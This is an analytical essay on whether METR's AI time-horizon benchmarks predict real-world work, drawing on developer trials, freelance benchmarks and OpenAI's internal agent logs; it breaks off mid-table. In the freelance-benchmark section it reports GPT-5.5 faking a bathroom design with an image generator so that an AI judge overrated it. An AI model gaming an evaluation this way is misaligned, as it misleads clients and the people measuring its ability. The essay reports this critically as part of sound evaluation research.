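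METR's data don't yet show this. The flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis ended at 30 minutes, and difficulty rose again for longer tasks. The general skills could still start to help on tasks longer than any in the data. The argument also holds only if those skills include the ones that METR's tasks hardly test, such as learning how an organisation works.

Kwa and colleagues argue that if anyone ever builds an AI system that can complete at least 80% of the tasks human experts can, whatever their length, the 80% horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. By definition, such a system's horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show when this would happen, and the whole rise could come in one jump with no sign of it in earlier data. Matching a typical professional would not be enough to make the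 horizon infinite. When METR treated its contractors as if they were AI agents, their 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, though METR considers that figure artificially low.

Growth could also speed up if k fell. Under the hazard formula, halving an agent's hazard at every point in a task multiplies its horizon by 2^(1/k). The horizon doubles if the hazard is constant (k = 1), grows 3.2-fold if k is 0.6, and grows 6.5-fold at the human value of 0.37. If k for AI agents fell from 0.6 to the human value while their hazards kept falling at the same pace, a four-month doubling time would shrink to two and a half months.

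Ord notes that k has barely changed as models have improved, and that progress so far has come from lower hazards throughout the task. The calculation also holds only if the hazard falls during each task. If the flat curves come from a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, halving every hazard only doubles the horizon. If the hazard rises during a task, halving it less than doubles the horizon. The dispute over repeated attempts therefore matters for estimating how fast horizons can grow.

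### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks AI lacks continual learning, the ability to keep what it learns on one job and do the next one better. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), he argues that employees are valuable less because of their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. A chatbot does about as well on its hundredth transcript as on its first, and its user can only keep rewriting the instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing a note for the next student.

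If he is right, time horizons can rise while AI makes slow progress on jobs. METR's tasks start from scratch, so an agent that can't learn from the previous month's work is at no disadvantage to the human contractor it is compared with, who is also new to the work.

The best reply is that AI may not need to learn as people do, provided that somebody writes the knowledge down. Some models can take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, or about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. An agent can read a project's code, history and old discussions at the start of every task, and so pick up much of what a maintainer has learned. Companies can also train the next model on records of the last one's work. Every copy of the new model then benefits, whereas a person who leaves takes their experience with them.

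Patel anticipated part of this reply. He grants that models pick up a good deal within a session, but says they lose it when the session ends or when the software condenses it into a summary. He had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. He expects notes to work best in programming, where much of the work is already text, and worse in jobs that depend on experience people can't easily put into words.

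The disagreement is about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge can be written down. METR's repository test could help to measure this. If current agents had the project's full history and still performed as the contractors' times predict, written notes would not be replacing experience. If they performed as the maintainers' times predict, Patel's objection would be much weaker for programming. The answer also affects whether forecasts should allow for a sudden jump in capability. Patel expects one if researchers solve continual learning, because many copies of a model could work in different jobs and pool what they learn. Such a jump would be hard to foresee from METR's horizons, which are measured on tasks where memory of earlier work doesn't help.

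## What do automatically scored tasks leave out?

METR's tasks give an agent no past experience to draw on. They also leave out many other parts of everyday work, mainly because METR has to score so many attempts. The data for its second suite contain 24,008 runs. At half an hour each, an expert would need about 12,000 hours to judge them, or about six years of full-time work. METR therefore uses tasks that a program can score, because a program costs almost nothing to run and scores consistently.

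A program can score a task only if success is defined in advance, so each task needs a clear goal and an answer in a fixed format. Runs are comparable only if they all start from the same state, so the agent works in a closed set of files that hardly changes unless the agent changes it. METR also leaves out colleagues, who would behave differently on every run. Very few of its tasks punish single mistakes, and in a passage that Witkin quotes, METR attributes this partly to the cost of timing people. If a single mistake ruined half of all eight-hour attempts, METR would have to pay for 16 hours of work, on average, to get one usable time.

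Naam describes the result as a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. Benchmark makers also select for difficulty. In a METR note on the limits of time horizons, a co-author of the 2025 study explains that benchmark makers mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. If they guess well, the benchmark will contain a lot of the work that AI is about to master and little of the work it will still be unable to do, which would make progress look faster than it is across all work.

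### Sixteen kinds of messiness

METR tried to measure how far its tasks were from real work. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real tasks harder, then gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a messiness score equal to the number of those features it had.

| What the features concern | METR's features | Example of such work |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and scoring | Comes from real life; scoring is not purely automatic; scoring rules are not explicit; no means of checking the work; solution must cover cases the instructions don't mention | Writing a report for a client who hasn't explained what a good one looks like |
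| Mistakes | Limited resources; no easy way to start again; irreversible mistakes are possible; others exploit poor choices | Bidding in an auction on a fixed budget |
| Surroundings | Environment changes by itself; real-time coordination; novel situation | Restoring a website during an outage, together with other engineers |
| Information | Must seek out information; hard to tell what another choice would have led to | Finding out why sales fell |
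| The agent itself | Must modify itself; must improve its own skills | Adding a tool for reading images before starting on a task that needs one |

The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

AI models did worse on messier tasks. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. But when Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half, success rates rose at similar speeds in both, and the messier half showed no sign of a plateau.

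Scores on the messier half of the tasks also kept rising, which supports extrapolation. If they had stalled, the trend would have described only tidy tasks. If messiness always sets performance back by the same number of doublings, a forecaster can correct for it by adding a fixed delay.

The support is limited because even the messier half of the tasks is fairly tidy. A research paper with a messiness score of 12 would be nearly 9 points above the suite's average. At 8 percentage points per point of messiness, that would lower an 80% success rate to about 10%. The relationship can't stay linear that far, since success rates can't fall below zero, but the calculation shows how far some real work lies outside the data. The comparison also can't show the effect of a feature that none of the tasks has, such as a long exchange with a manager, or reveal an obstacle that appears only when ten of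 the messiness features occur together.

Even a modest change of tasks can alter the trend. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although all the new tasks came from the same collection as most of the old ones. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The two doubling times have overlapping intervals and cover slightly different sets of models, so the true effect of changing the tasks could be smaller. Still, a suite of messy tasks would differ from the original far more than the revised suite did.

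Witkin argues that METR should have made the messier half its main result. Those tasks are the closest to real engineering work, and no model in the 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of them. The point about realism is fair, but the 30% figure is for models from early 2025. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly saturated an enlarged version of the same suite, so the figure must now be much higher. A single success rate also combines the effects of messiness and length. Isolating the effect of messiness requires comparing tasks of equal length, as METR did.

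### Horizons in other fields

Work can differ from METR's tasks in subject matter as well as messiness, and subject matter makes a larger difference. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to benchmarks from other fields. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software. For visual computer use, in which an agent reads a screen and clicks on it as a person would, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. The later METR note attributes this partly to poor perception. It also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, while its horizon on METR's software tasks was about two hours.

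A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, visual computer use would be 21 to 27 months behind software. METR found that the horizon for visual computer use was growing about as fast as the one for software, so the delay might stay the same. The self-driving horizon, however, had doubled only about 0.6 times a year, while a horizon with a four-month doubling time doubles three times a year. At those rates, the ratio between the two grows about fivefold each year, so a fixed delay cannot correct for the difference.

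Success also varies within a single field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone inside the company succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Some critics doubt that hours can measure difficulty across fields. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* lists tasks that are hard in different ways: digging a canal across Mexico by hand, factoring an enormous number, persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism. A person could estimate how many years each would take, but progress on one would be little evidence of progress on the others.

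### Is human time the wrong ruler?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a similar objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*, soon after METR's chart appeared. They praise the care that went into the problems, one of which has a 3,000-word specification for a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies. But they reject the premise that the time a human expert needs, 23 hours and 37 minutes for that problem, measures how difficult a problem is for AI. They also complain that METR's blog and tweets dropped the technical report's qualifications, and that enthusiasts on social media then extended the trend to nearly all mental work.

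METR answers that human time predicts AI success well on METR's own tasks. That justifies using the scale for those tasks, whatever the reason for the correlation, but it doesn't justify using it elsewhere. METR concedes in its note that the method doesn't work for every set of tasks, and gives the example of SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs from Upwork. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and the METR researcher still doesn't know why. Clients may set prices badly, which would make the result weaker evidence against human time as a measure. The result is still a warning, because the scale is supposed to work best on software tasks like these.

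In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked why AI that could do hour-long tasks hadn't taken over most of the hour-long tasks in people's jobs. He explained that horizons depend on the field, that a 50% success rate is too low for most uses, and that real tasks depend on context and on each other. METR accepts all three points in its note, and says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. It adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an AI system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways. METR and Ho therefore agree about what a horizon means today. Ho objects to reading the chart as a schedule for automating jobs, which leaves open whether the trend on METR's own tasks will continue.

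Witkin raises two further problems with the tasks themselves. The first is that models may have seen the answers. About 34% of the full HCAST collection, or 64 tasks, have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families METR used, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public task descriptions. He infers that memorised answers have inflated the horizons by an unknown amount.

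METR's check on Opus 4.6 gives a rough idea of how much memorisation could inflate the results. Leaving out the public tasks shortened the model's time horizon by three quarters of a doubling, or about three months of progress, though METR doubted that memorisation was the cause. The check excluded only tasks that METR counts as public, and a model may also have read solutions online to tasks that METR kept private.

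The second problem is that METR's payment scheme may have distorted the times it recorded, though it isn't clear whether they are too long or too short. Witkin argues that the people METR timed had a reason to work slowly because they earned $50 to $100 an hour. The bonuses he describes also gave them a reason to work fast. For a tester on $80 an hour whose task takes people four hours on average, finishing successfully adds half the hourly rate for each of those four hours, or $160, and being the fastest adds another $320. An extra hour of slow work earns $80 but may lose the $320. Someone with no hope of being fastest would still gain by going slowly, while METR itself worried that the scheme made people guess quickly or give up.

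METR acknowledges a more serious problem than the complaint about pay. It measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The METR note reports a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if those estimates are all too high or all too low. An error confined to the long tasks would distort the most recent part of the trend, where forecasters start their extrapolations.

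### Realistic tasks and whole jobs

Benchmark makers can avoid some of these limits by paying experts to score the work. OpenAI did this in *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. The AI system gets the instructions and any files it needs, and produces something a client might receive, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or slides. Other professionals then compare its work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

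The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human work in 47.6% of comparisons. Three months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. These are high scores for seven-hour tasks from a wide range of occupations, and they are evidence that AI is good at more than programming.

But the tasks are still self-contained. Someone has already decided what the work should be and collected the files. The system gets one attempt and can't ask the client questions. OpenAI acknowledged this, and when it gave GPT-5 shorter instructions with less context, the results got worse.

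Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that each task in a benchmark can be realistic while the benchmark as a whole leaves out most of a job. An accountant may spend a day on a report that GDPval could include, but also has to notice that the report is needed, collect figures from three departments, decide which figures to distrust, and defend the result in a meeting. Suppose the kind of work that GDPval tests takes up 30% of the accountant's hours and AI does it ten times as fast. The whole job then takes 73% of the original time, so the accountant can do 37% more work in the same hours. That is a large gain, but much smaller than a reader might expect from a system that matches experts on 70% of tasks.

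GDPval also shows that replacing the scoring program with human judges doesn't remove the other restrictions on tasks. The judges can assess open-ended work, but a fair comparison still requires giving everyone the same instructions and files.

### Testing judgement

METR's two judgement tasks from November 2026, designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, have no answer key. Kinniment and colleagues included them because AI research requires this kind of judgement.

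METR's staff found none of the designs from the design task useful, but the designs have improved somewhat. According to Newsroom America, METR rated the designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". The staff's finding and the higher rating can both be true if a design can be good enough to consider without being one that a researcher would use. The improvement is evidence that models' judgement is getting better, but a forecaster can do little with it, because nobody knows how far apart the two grades are, and two ratings are too few to tell a steady climb from a jump. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

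People did better than the models on the philosophical arguments. These probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of human-rated arguments. METR (2026) had used it two months earlier as one of five tasks in its evaluation of Opus 5.5. A test like this measures agreement with human raters, so a model would lose points if it identified a flaw that all the raters had missed.

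Anthropic's *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a similar test of whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals. Experienced researchers scored each from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, and a model succeeds when it prefers the same one as the researchers. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and chance agreement is 50%.

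With only 92 pairs, the model's 60% has a margin of about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance. The researchers' 77% is not very high either, even though Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the researchers felt strongly confident. They had to do this because a test question needs a right answer, and there isn't one where good researchers disagree. So here too, the need for a reliable score limits which tasks are included, and TASTE leaves out the close calls, on which a research group may most need good judgement.

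Picking between two proposals is also only a small part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the whole research process. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol.

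Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them hard to please. Still, the pattern fits METR's results. A programming benchmark would have counted the engineering as a success. The failures were in deciding what to test and what the results meant, which no program could have scored. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's new tasks, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended work.

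### Training on what a program can check

The METR note points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, and that companies train on such tasks extensively. To build a gradable benchmark that doesn't overstate real performance at all, METR would have to make more realistic tasks than the companies do, and the researcher considers this hard. The problem remains even if no test questions leak, because a model that has never seen METR's tasks may still have practised thousands like them. It has had far less practice at choosing a research direction.

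If AI improves faster on work that can be checked automatically, the gap between test scores and performance on other work should grow. Suppose that time horizons on checkable and uncheckable work both start at one hour, and that the first doubles every four months and the second every eight. After two years, the horizons would be 64 hours and 8 hours. A benchmark made of checkable tasks would show only the 64-hour horizon.

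METR's finding that messier tasks improved at a similar rate is only weak evidence against this, because most of the models in that comparison came out before companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, and a program could score even the messy tasks. Better evidence is that skills carry over. A model that learns to plan and check its work while programming may do the same when it designs an experiment, and nobody has reported training Opus 5.5 to design evaluations for METR.

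Whether a task can be checked automatically can't fully explain how well agents do it. In OpenAI's figures, agents were least successful at writing code for serving models, which engineers can test, and most successful at monitoring training runs, which involves deciding whether something looks wrong. Working in a company's codebase requires a lot of context, which may matter more here than whether a program can grade the result.

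Companies could also try to train models to judge research proposals. With tens of thousands of verdicts like the ones in TASTE, a company could reward a model for agreeing with experienced researchers, and scores on such tests would probably rise quickly. The model would then have learned which proposals researchers like, but those proposals may not lead to good research. To train a model to predict which ones do, the company would have to wait for the research to be done.

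## How large is the gap on real work, and is it growing?

If companies train AI mostly on work that a program can check, benchmarks should overstate what AI does in real jobs, and by more each year. Researchers and AI companies have published a good deal of evidence on this from real work since 2025. The results are hard to combine because they use different measures, such as how fast people work with AI, whether a project would accept AI-written code, whether a client would accept the AI's work, and how often an agent does what a company's own staff asked for.

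### Developers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers from large open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they expected to take an hour or two, according to *Linkpost METR measuring the impact of early 2025 AI on*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. In this first trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's report on a second trial (METR, 2026).

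METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) calls this slowdown surprising, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. But a tool can complete many tasks and still slow developers down. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If a quarter of the agent's results are usable, the developer still has to do the other three quarters of the tasks by hand, so the average task takes 65 minutes (20 plus three quarters of 60). In this example, the agent saves time only if more than a third of its results are usable.

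AI tools have changed so much since then that the first trial's 2025 result is now mainly of historical interest. The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and covered more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

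METR believes the true speedup was larger than measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, probably in part because pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

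A few missing tasks of this kind can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, and with AI, 80 hours of it takes 4% less time and the other 20 hours of it gets done ten times as fast. All the work then takes about 79 hours, a speedup of 1.27. If the developer submits only the first 80 hours of work, the trial measures a speedup of 1.04.

The tasks developers did submit give some support to this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. Developers could therefore partly predict where AI would help, so it would probably have helped more on the tasks they held back. But a 12% gain is small, and the data can't show how much larger the gain would have been on tasks nobody submitted.

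Other estimates are higher. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, treat 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI doubles coding speed at leading AI companies. They also cite an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff in which the average answer was a factor of four. These figures describe people with better tools doing different work, so they don't contradict the trial. They also rely more on judgement, and METR's first trial showed how badly developers can misjudge their own speedup.

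The two trials suggest that AI became more useful over 2025, but they can't show whether its usefulness grew as fast as benchmark scores. METR considers the second trial very weak evidence about the size of the increase. Timing tasks also gets harder as agents improve. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and others used AI for different kinds of tasks than they would have done by hand, so the hours they saved may not accurately measure the value they gained.

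### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR's review of AI-written code compares SWE-bench Verified with real standards more directly. It found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The reasons for rejection matter for forecasts because poor style is easier to fix than code that doesn't work.

METR found that the mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more changes that didn't solve the problem. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many issues where the earlier model had failed the tests, Opus 4's changes fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. A count of accepted changes would miss much of Opus 4's progress, while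 the automated score would overstate its usefulness.

Whether the gap was growing depends on the project. In Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 21 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the acceptance rate rose 12 points a year faster than the score, with a standard error of 10 points. With five models and three projects, the overall estimate of a widening gap could easily be due to the choice of projects.

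The gap may be larger for bigger changes. The original human fixes in METR's larger review changed about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR review covered harder tasks, where the human changes averaged more than 500 lines. Four of the AI-written changes that staff reviewed had passed the tests, but none of the four was good enough to merge. Four is a tiny sample, and all of them came from a single early-2025 model. A model with a 50% chance of producing a mergeable change each time would still fail all four 6% of the time. Still, forecasts mostly concern large pieces of work, and the larger review contained few of those.

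### Freelance projects

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) tests AI on a much wider range of work. It consists of 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork, including architecture, animation, data analysis and product design. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. For each project, an AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

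At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators judged 46% of the failed projects to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, with some overlap. Some agents delivered videos that stopped early or drawings of a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

The best completion rate on the freelance projects rose about sixfold in less than eight months, to 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 achieved that rate, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that Fable 5's first score covered only 218 of the projects, but its rate would have been 14.6% even if it had failed all the others. With 240 projects, the margin of error is about five percentage points either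 way, which is too small to explain the rise.

Some of the gain comes from a better setup rather than better models. The launch tests allowed $30 of computing per project, while the new ones allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. Agents also got up to 24 hours and more professional software, and a second agent criticised their work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this last step improved results. A client would benefit from the better setup too, so the gain is still real.

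Even the new scores are low compared with METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, close to the median length of an RLI project, but it completed only 4% of the RLI projects. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. Many RLI projects require an agent to operate graphical software, and METR had found far shorter time horizons for that than for programming.

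The Center for AI Safety tried to convert its RLI results into time horizons but couldn't, because success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. If anything, they rose slightly. Current models couldn't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. Without a horizon for RLI, forecasters can't calculate how much METR's horizons overstate success on these projects, or how many doublings to add to a forecast.

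The automation rate is also difficult to extrapolate. It doubled about 2.7 times in under eight months, but three more doublings would take it past 100%. Even a high rate wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on RLI to go with real usefulness, but RLI's projects are self-contained, like GDPval's tasks, and exclude any work that requires talking to the client.

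The RLI team also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. They calibrated it so that its average rate on older models matched the human average of about 3%. Its rates for newer models were far too high, at 17.9% instead of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% instead of 8.3% for Opus 4.8. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had made the result look good by producing the picture with an image generator, which a judge would notice only by opening the underlying 3D model. The AI judge still ranked the models well, but a forecaster who trusted its scores would have greatly overestimated how fast they were improving.

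### More code, fewer extra releases

Faster work may not lead to a matching increase in finished products. In September 2026 the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. At the upper figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

The difference could arise even if the extra code was good. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 36 of them spent coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, the release takes 77 hours, so the team can make 1.3 times as many releases in the same time. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and testing it with users, limits the gain.

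Other explanations fit the same two numbers. Developers may have split their work into smaller pieces, which raises activity without producing more, or started projects they hadn't yet released. They may also have put more into each release. The figures are strong evidence against treating coding activity as a measure of output, but they can't be used to determine how AI's ability on a given task compares with its benchmark score.

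### What the company logs show

Only the AI companies can see how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. In September 2026 OpenAI published success rates from January to July for tasks of different lengths. An AI agent classified each task's outcome, and the task lengths were estimates of how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

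OpenAI followed this in November with the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Results also varied by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

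In September, OpenAI claimed that it now had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. If success keeps falling with task length as it does between the two October rates, agents would complete about one in six three-day tasks on their own. The claim is compatible with the logs only if an intern can fail most tasks of that length or get help with them.

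Agents can be valuable even at these success rates. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* describes a survey of 101 research staff, whose median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its people to keep its coding agents for three months. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports another poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024. Respondents didn't have to act on their answers, so these polls are weaker evidence than a trial.

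In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used the logs to make the most direct comparison yet between benchmarks and real work. He estimated that agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. His estimate for Google was nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He calculated that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implied. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't confirm this.

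### Checking the factor of 33

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's formula has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope, so two success rates are enough to solve for both. The table uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the typical task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
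| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied slope | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October figure for the 80% horizon is the same as Naam's. This is partly luck, because he raised his estimate to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, while this calculation makes no such allowance and extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to 15 minutes. But the match shows that his figure is reasonable and doesn't depend on an unusual reading of the charts.

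Whether the gap is widening depends heavily on which success rate defines the horizon. A four-month doubling time would multiply a horizon by 3.4 in seven months. The 50% horizon in the logs grew 2.6-fold, not far behind, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The 80% result is fragile. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, that month's 80% horizon would have been nine minutes, and at 12% it would have been 17 minutes. A one-point change could therefore turn slow growth into near doubling or a slight decline. The 50% horizons change much less because they are closer to the data.

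The range of tasks that agents at OpenAI can sometimes complete seems to have grown faster than their reliability. METR's benchmark had shown the same pattern a year earlier, when Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon but not the 80% one. So at least part of the apparent gap between tests and real work may be a gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding reliably, which the benchmark also shows.

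The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also an estimate. His factor of 33 implies an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours (33 times 16 minutes), and his factor of 41 implies about six hours (41 times nine minutes). These horizons are converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. The conversion uses a rule of thumb that five points double the 80% horizon, so if it is off by five points, the true factor is half or twice the estimate. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI used in October, so 15 is probably too low for a fair comparison.

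The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. The horizon estimated from the logs was a little over two hours in October. Faisal reported a horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's newer tasks, which is about 18 times as long, or just over four doublings.

### Unclear requests, chosen tasks and expert times

Part of the remaining gap may arise because real staff sometimes ask for something impossible or forget to say what they want, whereas a benchmark maker can remove tasks that nobody could complete. If 10% of real requests are like this, an agent must succeed on 89% of the reasonable ones to succeed on 80% overall. With October's slope, the measured 80% horizon would then be 2.9 times too short, but the 50% horizon only 1.4 times. If 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, and a real one would have no 80% horizon.

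Naam tried to correct for this in OpenAI's data and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. The size of the correction still matters for the factor of 33, as the calculation shows. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so some of the difference between OpenAI's 16 minutes and Google's nine may come from the adjustment and not from the agents.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warned that changes in those choices could account for part of the improvement since March. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing code for serving models. If staff delegate equal numbers of each, the success rate is 52%. If they learn to delegate three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it rises to about 66%, even though the agents are no better. Staff may also delegate harder work as they come to trust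 agents, which would hide real progress. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more higher-level and longer tasks, so the change in the success rate could overstate or understate progress.

A difference in whose time is counted could explain more of the gap than either of these. METR bases its task lengths on people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's estimates may assume one of its own researchers, who would finish the same task much faster. In METR's small test on its own code, contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers. Adding this to OpenAI's 16 minutes gives 80 to 109 minutes for a newcomer, which reduces Naam's factor of 33 to between five and seven.

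Such a large correction needs better evidence than four small issues. It also makes a widening gap harder to explain. If a newcomer always needs 64 extra minutes, a horizon that doubles from 80 to 160 minutes in newcomers' time rises sixfold in employees' time, from 16 to 96 minutes. Timing alone should have made the gap shrink, so if the gap widened, something else was slowing progress on real work.

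METR and OpenAI also define success differently, which could make the real gap larger than Naam's figure. METR's agents get no help, but the successes in OpenAI's September data included tasks where people had intervened. That data also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 35 of 100 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 35% to 65%. An AI classifier may also overrate AI work, as the RLI judge did, although OpenAI limited its analysis to tasks whose outcome it could establish.

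### Twenty months, or no fixed delay

For a forecaster, the size of the gap matters less than whether it stays the same. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real work and the benchmark both double every four months, real work reaches any given horizon about 20 months after the benchmark. Google's factor of 41 gives a lag of 21 months. Naam points out that even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings, which would take 28 months at that pace.

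If the horizon on real work grows more slowly than the benchmark horizon, the delay between them gets longer with every doubling. The next table starts from Naam's figures for OpenAI, which put the 80% horizon at nearly nine hours on the benchmark and 16 minutes in real work. It assumes throughout that the benchmark horizon doubles every four months.

| 80% horizon | Benchmark reaches it in | Real work, doubling every 4 months | Real work, doubling every 8 months |
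|---|---|---|---|
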